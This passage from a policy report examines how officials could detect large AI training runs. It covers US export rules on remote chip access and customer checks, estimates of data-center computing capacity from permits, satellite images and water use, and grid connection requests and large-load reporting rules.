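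The bureau also announced a broad reading of a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" based in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now maintains that this phrase has always included a company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. The 2023 control can therefore apply to sites below the new threshold. If a Chinese company rented 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data center, it would have only 9.5 million TPP but 60% of the site's computing power. The bureau advises companies that have violated this control to report themselves, which could give officials a record of past rentals.

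### Checks on customers and their owners

To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the foreign data center's KYC checks and be able to give it to the bureau. The checks must cover whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The bureau wants to stop companies from using restructurings or spinoffs to escape the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

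If a data center refuses to answer or does not have the information, the rule treats that as a red flag. The bureau will then presume the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead, so sellers have a strong reason to demand answers. For an official, a missing answer is weak evidence about training, because the operator may be protecting its customers' confidentiality or may never have collected the details.

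These checks may produce information on training as well as ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data centers get statements from customers about how they will use the chips, including for model training, and track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers. Operators that follow this advice will have records of both. The customers' statements would be self-reported, but an official could compare them with the hours of use and the network configuration.

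Companies keep most of this information in their files until the bureau asks for it. Apart from license applications, they send the bureau only one filing about customers without being asked. It covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. Computing power used only for such systems is exempt from the new license requirement if the seller reports the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The filing therefore links a named customer to an amount of computing power and its use, but only for a use that the bureau considers harmless.

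### Five more countries and the monthly reports

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the bureau's summary of the rule names only the other five countries.

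Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in the United States, provided that the bureau receives monthly reports. The exporter or other party making the transfer files them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the duty does not fall on the US recipient as such. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) gives the contents:

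- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and product code
- the TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so officials should learn of a transaction within about five weeks. If a report listed 10,000 B300 chips, at about 54,000 TPP each, they would equal about 34,000 H100s.

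A monthly report has to name end users and parent companies, whereas a customs entry may name only the importer. The reports would give officials a regular count of the advanced chips that US companies receive in these five countries. They don't cover rental customers, hours of use or training, so they are evidence only of capacity.

### What 12 million TPP could train

The National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed it. At 40% of peak speed for 90 days, 758 H100s would perform:

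**758 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP**

This is about a fortieth of 10^26 FLOP and less than a hundredth of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example of a frontier run. At the same speed, the chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Even with 8-bit numbers throughout and nine months of computing, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of 10^26.

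A restricted company that stays below the threshold therefore can't carry out a frontier run at that data center. But exceeding the threshold doesn't show that a company is training a frontier model, because the rule counts access to computing power whether the customer trains models or runs finished ones, and a modest chatbot service could need 758 H100s.

Large operators will reach the threshold easily because it is an absolute amount. An operator with 17,544 GB300 chips, as many as Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025, would exceed it by renting less than 1.5% of them to Chinese companies. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, but the bureau never enforced it and has now formally rescinded it.

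A low threshold does help with detection, because customer records can then reveal groups of chips that are too small to find by their power demand, and several such groups might belong to the same customer. With servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw about 1 MW, which would hardly stand out in a large data center's permits or electricity readings. The bureau's May 2025 guidance had suggested scrutiny of data centers above 10 MW.

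### Training runs the rules don't reach

Google, SpaceXAI and other developers that own their data centers have no outside provider that an official could ask. The official would have to question the developer or rely on evidence from outside the building.

These rules also largely exclude US developers that rent their chips. The 2024 proposal would have required training reports only for foreign customers, and the November rule counts only companies from restricted countries. Anthropic could rent a million chips from Amazon in the United States without triggering either. The monthly reports would cover chips that a US company received in Malaysia, but not chips in Virginia or Texas.

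Another gap is that the new control covers only data centers outside the United States, as the National Law Review points out. As written, it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in a US data center. The 2024 proposal would have covered such a company if it was training a large enough model.

A tenant may also lease a whole site and bring its own chips. The landlord then supplies space, power and cooling, and may know little about the computing. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) notes that such operators may have assumed that US export rules did not apply to them. It advises them to find out which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. The landlord has to rely mostly on the tenant's answers, because it has no chip-hour records of its own to check them against.

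A customer could also rent from several unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at each. The rule counts linked data centers together, but two competitors that share no workloads would probably not count as linked. A developer renting 750 H100s from each provider would need 43 providers to reach 32,000, and slow connections between them would make training much less efficient. The method is more plausible for smaller models, or for reinforcement learning, where many chips can generate attempts separately.

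### Objections on cost and privacy

Companies already count chip-hours to bill their customers, so a basic record of who rented how much should cost little. The November rule requires much more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Operators may also have to find out what those customers do for others, and their existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Some would have to renegotiate these contracts in the 90 days they have to obtain a license.

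The bureau justifies these demands by arguing that controlling shipments achieves little if the same company can rent the chips nearby. Ownership checks are meant to stop a restricted company from renting through a subsidiary with a different name. This is a good argument for checking large customers. It is less convincing for a customer renting just over 758 H100s, far fewer than a frontier run needs, unless officials can add up its rentals from different providers.

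The bureau may also lack the authority to impose the whole rule. WilmerHale notes that the bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to control remote access. If a court agreed, officials could lose some of the customer information that the rule has just begun to generate.

CDT raised privacy objections to the 2024 proposal. It supported the aim of tracking malicious use of cloud services but argued that the reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what providers may disclose about their users. The act requires the government to use a subpoena or other legal process to get details such as a subscriber's telephone and credit card numbers. CDT also warned that keeping so much information for long periods might violate European data protection law. It asked the department to drop the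 compulsory reports, limit them to companies outside the act, or explain how the reports complied with the act. It also asked for less data and shorter retention.

Subpoenas would protect customers better than routine reports, but they work only once officials know whom to ask about. An unusual grid connection or chip shipment could raise suspicion, and officials could then subpoena the provider to find out who was renting the chips. Routine reports would be more useful for finding a customer that no other record had revealed.

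The November rule reduces one privacy problem by leaving most customer checks in company files, where the bureau can request them. But it creates another by making data centers share information about their customers with the companies that sell them chips. Officials could detect large training runs without much of the personal data in the 2024 proposal. Each customer's name and owners, number of chips, hours of use and type of network would be enough to identify the few capable of a 10^26 FLOP run.

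## Locating and sizing data centers from permits, images and water use

When a developer owns its data centers, no cloud provider holds customer records, but the buildings still need local permits and their cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of 96 data centers, which have a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. An official can do the same by finding a site, dating its construction, identifying the cooling equipment, and converting the cooling capacity into IT power and then into chips. The result is evidence of computing capacity, and each conversion adds to the error.

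### Finding candidate sites

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post. These sources may name only a city or county, so its analysts then search satellite images of the area for cleared land and new buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large cleared area there with buildings that looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

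From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, which are long boxes in regular rows beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States is usually an open gray lot with transformers and cables

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (a US science policy organization), says that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Substations are a less reliable sign of a data center in China and the Gulf, where operators often put them indoors. The federation also doubts that analysts could find large data centers in satellite images without some idea of where to look.

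The public catalog has grown quickly. At launch, it covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten used that share, which is now out of date. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the catalog's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

A data center can be missing from Epoch AI's catalog without being hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries. It also warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A site's absence from the catalog is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

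### What the permits disclose

Companies typically need building, air quality and water permits for a data center, and many US local governments publish the files online. The applications can include blueprints, the address, the number of planned buildings and the owner. They are among the best sources on future plans because a company has to file them before it builds.

Air permits are especially useful for estimating power. Nearly every data center needs one because its backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and operators often install enough to run the whole site at peak during a blackout. If a permit listed 50 generators of 3 MW each, the estimated peak would be about 150 MW. But this method increasingly underestimates the largest AI data centers, because some have much less backup capacity than peak demand.

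Gas turbines that supply a site's everyday electricity need an air permit too. The permit is one of the few public records of behind-the-meter power, but companies don't always keep to it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. It won approval for 15 permanent ones that July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

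Permits can also be out of date, since a company may shrink, expand or delay a project after filing. They often leave out the name of the company that will use the chips, and Epoch AI notes that rental agreements for particular sites are often secret.

### Dating the construction

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images with pixels 10 meters across, sharp enough to show when a company clears the land and puts on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 cm or less. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can block the view.

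Dated images can reveal errors in company announcements. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 showed that Khazna had not finished laying the foundations, and the visible steelwork was still incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." In October 2024, it had also promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

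The start of operation is harder to date, because workers install the servers indoors. Epoch AI usually estimates it by adding a few months to the date of the last visible milestone. For example, it assumed that Google's first building in Omaha opened six months after the roof was complete.

Forecasts are even less certain. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than the 1.11 million it now estimates. But the large sites Epoch AI had tracked by then took between 1 and 3.6 years of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, so an official should have many months to study such a site before it is running at that scale.

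### Converting cooling equipment into IT power

The size of the cooling system limits how much IT power a building can use. To estimate that limit, an analyst first has to identify the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, such as the 24-fan units at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A cooling tower has fewer and much larger fans and removes heat by evaporating water.

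Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can ruin the estimate. Epoch AI at first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's model also can't size Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

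For equipment it can identify, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. Two formulas then give the power:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others. If a large cloud company had 100 chillers of 1.5 MW each and a cooling overhead of 1.1, the building could support about 136 MW of IT power and 164 MW of total power.

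Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison may make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data and some of the reference figures were themselves estimates. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

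At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, a permit document supports the model's estimate of cooling capacity. One building has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through the towers, which is equivalent to about 212 MW under standard industry conversions.

This confirms the cooling capacity, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives only 79 MW of IT power per building. Google presumably installed much more cooling than the computers normally need. An official who mistook the towers' capacity for IT power would overestimate the building's IT power by a factor of more than 2.5.

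Several independent estimates are safer than one. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI estimated the facility power per building from six sources, including reported power figures, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. These numbers are maximums. According to Epoch AI, the data centers in the catalog typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

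### Converting IT power into chips

The number of chips follows from the power that each one needs:

**Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 57,000 such chips at 1,000 watts each.

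Images don't show which chips a data center contains. Unless the company discloses the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

These site estimates and the chip ledger share some data, so an official should be careful when comparing them. Epoch AI bases its figure for the chips xAI owns on its analysis of xAI's data centers, so agreement between that figure and the site estimates would confirm nothing. Epoch AI avoids this circularity in its own site estimates by using only the independent parts of the ledger.

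The result depends heavily on the type of chip. The table compares four US sites with two in China, using Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for the Chinese figures.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
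| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity. Across the data centers in the table, computing capacity per megawatt varies by a factor of 2.6, which is more than the usual error in estimating power.

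Computing capacity per megawatt also rises over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, capacity per megawatt at record-setting sites doubles about every two years.

### Google Omaha, building by building

Epoch AI estimates that Google Omaha currently has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028.

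| Building | Start of operation | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents | Added by this building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 158 MW | 88,000 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 237 MW | 199,000 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 316 MW | 503,000 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 401,000 |

The site would go from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt to about 2,290, or 2.7 times as many. Each building uses 79 MW, but the fifth would add ten times as much computing capacity as the first because its chips would be newer. An official who applied today's ratio to the planned 395 MW would expect only about 332,000 H100-equivalents.

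The figures for 2028 are much less certain than the current ones. Epoch AI expects a fourth and a fifth building because Google has cleared enough land for them, but the land was still empty in May 2026. To estimate when the fourth building will open, Epoch AI assumes that work on its foundation began later that month and that construction will take as long as it did for the third. The site page also gives a capital cost of $9.0 billion, but Epoch AI calculates cost from IT power, so the cost can't be used to check the size.

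If Google used all 199,000 H100-equivalents for one training run at 40% of peak speed, it could complete 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days. Whether it has done so is unknown. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative."

### Huawei's site in Horinger

Epoch AI had a draft air permit for Omaha, but its study of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, relied mainly on images, company disclosures and estimates of chip sales. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) divide the campus into three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four completed buildings have dense cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

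Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press report on the study, gives two figures that Epoch AI used to check the 286 MW estimate for the four buildings: 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. They suggest that the estimate is about right. Epoch AI's site page lists only about 216 MW for the same buildings because Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area.

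Three of the buildings appeared to be operating. One image showed condensed water vapor above cooling towers. Others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. Epoch AI also noticed parked cars in front of one building. For the fourth building, it found a local government notice of a completion filing in September 2026 and allowed three more months for installing servers.

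Cottier and Bye assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three operating buildings, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform 1.1–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The site could therefore probably carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, though an official couldn't determine its size to within a factor of three.

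Moving fans and water vapor show that a building is producing heat, but not what its computers are doing. Thermal images have the same limitation. SatVu (2025), a company that takes thermal images from space, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters and said that it revealed activity inside almost as it happened. The data center's owner mines bitcoin, which turns electricity into heat just as training and inference do.

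Company statements can help show what a site is used for. VNET, which operates another large campus in Inner Mongolia, has said that the campus handles requests related to training. Epoch AI names ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips there. By contrast, TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans to train on them. An official looking at satellite images might easily mistake that site for a training cluster.

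### Why water is a weak measure

A withdrawal permit sets the most water a site may take from a river or the ground. A utility bill shows how much the customer actually used, usually over a month or more. The bill is better evidence of the site's activity, but an official can estimate computing from it only if the cooling system evaporates water.

In an evaporative system, warm water flows through a cooling tower, where a small part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Removing 1 MW of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 9,500 gallons (36,000 liters) of water a day, so removing 79 MW, the IT power of one Omaha building, would take about 750,000 gallons a day.

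A data center can run a large computing load while using little water. In a closed-loop system with air-cooled chillers, the same water circulates through sealed pipes and fans release the heat into the air, so the system needs little new water after the first filling. Stargate Abilene has air-cooled chillers, so it could use less water for cooling than a single building in Omaha despite having ten times as much IT power.

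Even a permit for an evaporative system can be misleading. The Omaha permit document lists 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 208 million gallons a day, but this is the water circulating through the towers, and nearly all of it returns to the cooling system. At full capacity, the towers would evaporate only about 2 million gallons a day. An official who read the flow as consumption would overestimate water use at least a hundredfold.

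Suppose a building with cooling towers used 22.5 million gallons of water in 30 days. If all of it evaporated, the building produced about 79 MW of heat. But operators also drain some water to prevent mineral buildup. If this building drained one gallon for every four that evaporated, the same water use would mean only 63 MW of heat. In cold weather, part of the heat passes directly into the air, so water use can fall in winter even if the computing load stays the same. Some sites combine cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, as the first Colossus site does, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

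Water records are useful for a rough check. Heavy use at a building with cooling towers suggests that the equipment is running, and a sudden increase may help date the opening of a new building. A monthly total can't distinguish training from inference, and it would reach an official long after the computing had begun.

### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for finding a data center in satellite images at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below this size, the cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings.

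| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Rarely on a building this small |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

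A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings of that size need cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers next to a small building is therefore a good reason to check whether it is a data center.

The evidence for the limit comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

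A national search would also be harder than recognizing data centers in a sample, because the program would have to examine millions of buildings, and even a low error rate would produce a long list of factories and hospitals to check. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection "primarily conceptual at present." Ten megawatts is probably best understood as the size above which an analyst can confirm a suspected data center.

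This limit is low enough for current frontier training, because 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than two years for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It would be too high for some proposed international agreements, which would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would look like a supermarket from above and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

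Better chips will also allow more computing to escape detection, because the size of the cooling equipment depends on power rather than on computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that the fifth building in Omaha will add about 5,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 10 MW site with the same chips would have about 51,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the projection is right, by 2028 a site near the limit of detection could complete a training run that would have been among the largest in early 2025.

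### Tracking chips or buildings

The main argument for tracking chips instead of looking for buildings is that capable sites are getting smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller sites are harder to find, while a registry that follows every new chip from the factory to a monitored site works much the same whether the chips end up in groups of 100 or 100,000. Tracking is also practical for now because few companies make the chips and memory.

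Data centers can be tracked through their large power and cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI points out that billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without massive chillers. Governments can also take satellite images without anyone's consent, while a chip registry needs the cooperation of manufacturers, buyers and probably other states. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

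A registry would also miss the millions of chips that companies have already installed, so someone would first have to find those through declarations by their owners or a search for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search is necessary only when an agreement begins, provided that tracking then catches every new chip. Several of the eight proposals they survey combine both methods. For example, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes chip registries and satellite surveillance.

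An official looking for a training run above 10^26 FLOP today has good reason to start with buildings, because most of the sites needed for one are large and no complete chip registry exists. Chip records matter more for smaller sites, and they can also correct the weakest step in sizing a large site. If delivery records show which chips went to Omaha, the official no longer has to guess whether a megawatt there supports 500 H100-equivalents or 5,000.

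## Reading grid connection requests and energy reports

A large data center needs a strong grid connection, its own power plant, or both. A company that wants a connection files an interconnection request, usually more than a year before the site opens, and this request is evidence of the site's capacity. Once the site is running, the utility meters its electricity, and those readings come closer to showing the site's activity.

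### From request to power

In the United States, an applicant usually sends a grid connection request to the local utility or the company that owns the nearby transmission lines. The requests are therefore spread over many companies, and an official has no single national list to search. Regional grid operators run the transmission system in much of the country, including PJM Interconnection, which covers much of the Midwest and East Coast. PJM (2025) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, that taking these requests away from local companies would be a significant change.

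An applicant for a grid connection states where and when it needs power and what its peak demand will be. The utility needs the peak figure to build lines with enough capacity, but *Information is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't describe how demand will vary. The applicant generally doesn't have to name the chips or the AI developer that will use them.

| Stage | What happens | What an official can learn |
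|---|---|---|
| Request | The applicant asks for a number of megawatts at a given place | The most power the site might draw |
| Study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new load and list the lines and transformers it needs | Roughly when the grid could supply the site |
| Agreement | The applicant commits money to the connection | That the applicant is probably serious |
| Construction | The utility builds the substation and lines | A likely opening date, which satellite images can confirm |
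| Power | The utility turns on the connection, and demand rises as servers arrive | The first meter readings |

An official can estimate the number of chips from a grid connection request in the same way as from a building's cooling capacity. If a large cloud company asked for 1,000 MW, a peak PUE of 1.2 would leave about 833 MW of IT power. At 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly the ratio at several recent US sites, the site could hold about one million H100-equivalents. If the site opened two years later, newer chips could raise that to around two million.

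### Why a queue overstates what companies will build

Grid companies call the list of pending requests a queue. In August 2026, KUT News, a public radio newsroom in Austin, put the Texas queue for large electricity users at about 474 GW. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* links to a report that gives 438 GW.

Companies can't build most of the 474 GW in the Texas queue soon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. That averages 20 GW, and the Texas queue is about 24 times as large. It would take about 340 million H100s to use 474 GW, but customers worldwide had bought only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of the applicants are not data centers, but Utility Dive also notes that projected growth in electricity demand far exceeds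 the supply of chips.

Connection queues can overstate planned demand, partly because a developer can file the same project in several places. A company that wants a single 1 GW site might apply to four utilities and build wherever it can get power first. The four queues would total 4 GW. The utilities may not notice, especially if the company files under different names. Some applicants are speculators who hope to sell land together with its place in the queue.

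Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data center. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, set a study fee of at least $100,000 for users of 75 MW or more. A developer planning a $35 billion site like New Carlisle could pay that fee for many possible sites before choosing one. The law also makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but a duplicate in Ohio or Virginia could still go unnoticed.

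To estimate how much of a queue will become real demand, an official has to discount each request:

**Expected demand = sum of (requested power × chance of completion × share of the request used)**

If each of the four requests had a 25% chance of completion and the site would use its full 1 GW, the expected demand would be 1 GW, which is correct. But an official who treated the requests as independent would calculate a 32% chance that the company builds nothing and a 26% chance that it builds two or more sites, when it will build exactly one. Officials therefore need to identify duplicate requests as well as estimate completion rates.

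The total depends heavily on the completion rate. If 5% of the Texas queue led to working connections, it would add 24 GW of demand, and 20% would add 95 GW. Texas officials ordered an audit of the queue in August 2026. The audit's most useful result for estimating future capacity would be the share of requests at each stage that end in a working connection.

The Department of Energy wants similar information for PJM's region. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the department argued, in a filing with FERC, for continuously tracking whether each project starts operating, shrinks, falls behind or is canceled. The department wants the right customers to pay for new power plants, but the same records would let an official calculate completion rates.

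Higher charges could also discourage speculative requests. In June 2026 FERC criticized PJM's rules for lacking a standard agreement under which large users bear the costs and risks of the grid upgrades they need, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Such agreements would mostly affect projects past the study stage, so early requests might remain cheap.

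For an official interested in one site, a signed agreement, a building permit and cleared land at that address are much better evidence that the project will be completed than the request alone. The official doesn't need to know the completion rate of the whole queue.

### Federal rules for users above 50 MW

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large electricity users. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) reports that the orders cover users above 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts (kV). FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) is the order addressed to PJM.

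Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM responded on November 16 by proposing to study requests from large users and power plants together in a single one-year review. If FERC accepts the proposal, it would probably be easier for officials to match a planned data center with the power plants meant to supply it.

The June orders don't apply to utilities outside the six regional operators' areas, as Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) notes. They also don't cover the main Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. These are serious gaps for anyone tracking AI training, because Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia and Stargate Abilene in Texas are all outside the operators' areas.

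PJM has already started a register of large electricity users. It proposed the register as part of a plan that would also have let it cut off new large users during shortages if they had not arranged matching new generation. FERC kept the register but rejected most of the plan on October 9 because the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Since October 12, utilities have had to report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (FOX 32 Chicago). The threshold is 50 MW, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on US data center rules.

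This threshold happens to be useful for finding frontier training runs. A 50 MW site could run about 36,000 H100s, which would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. A smaller site with the same chips would be unlikely to exceed 10^26 FLOP in that time. Like the size limit for satellite images, the threshold will become less useful as chips improve. With the chips projected for Omaha in 2028, a 50 MW site could perform about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period.

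A second set of federal rules covers grid reliability. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for power companies, which FERC can make mandatory. Data centers worry NERC because they can change their power demand within seconds. On July 16 FERC ordered NERC to propose standards for "computational loads" by the end of 2026, along with criteria for registering the companies behind them, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center* (2026). Computational loads include AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. 商傳媒 reports that NERC has since filed standards for sites of 50 MW or more with a supply voltage of at least 100 kV.

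Maksimov argues that registration would require data center companies to submit simulation data, the settings of their protective equipment and real-time consumption profiles. An official could learn far more about a site's behavior from these than from the single peak figure in an interconnection request. But grid engineers would collect the data to prevent blackouts, and companies wouldn't have to identify the computing jobs behind a change in demand.

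### Surveys of energy use

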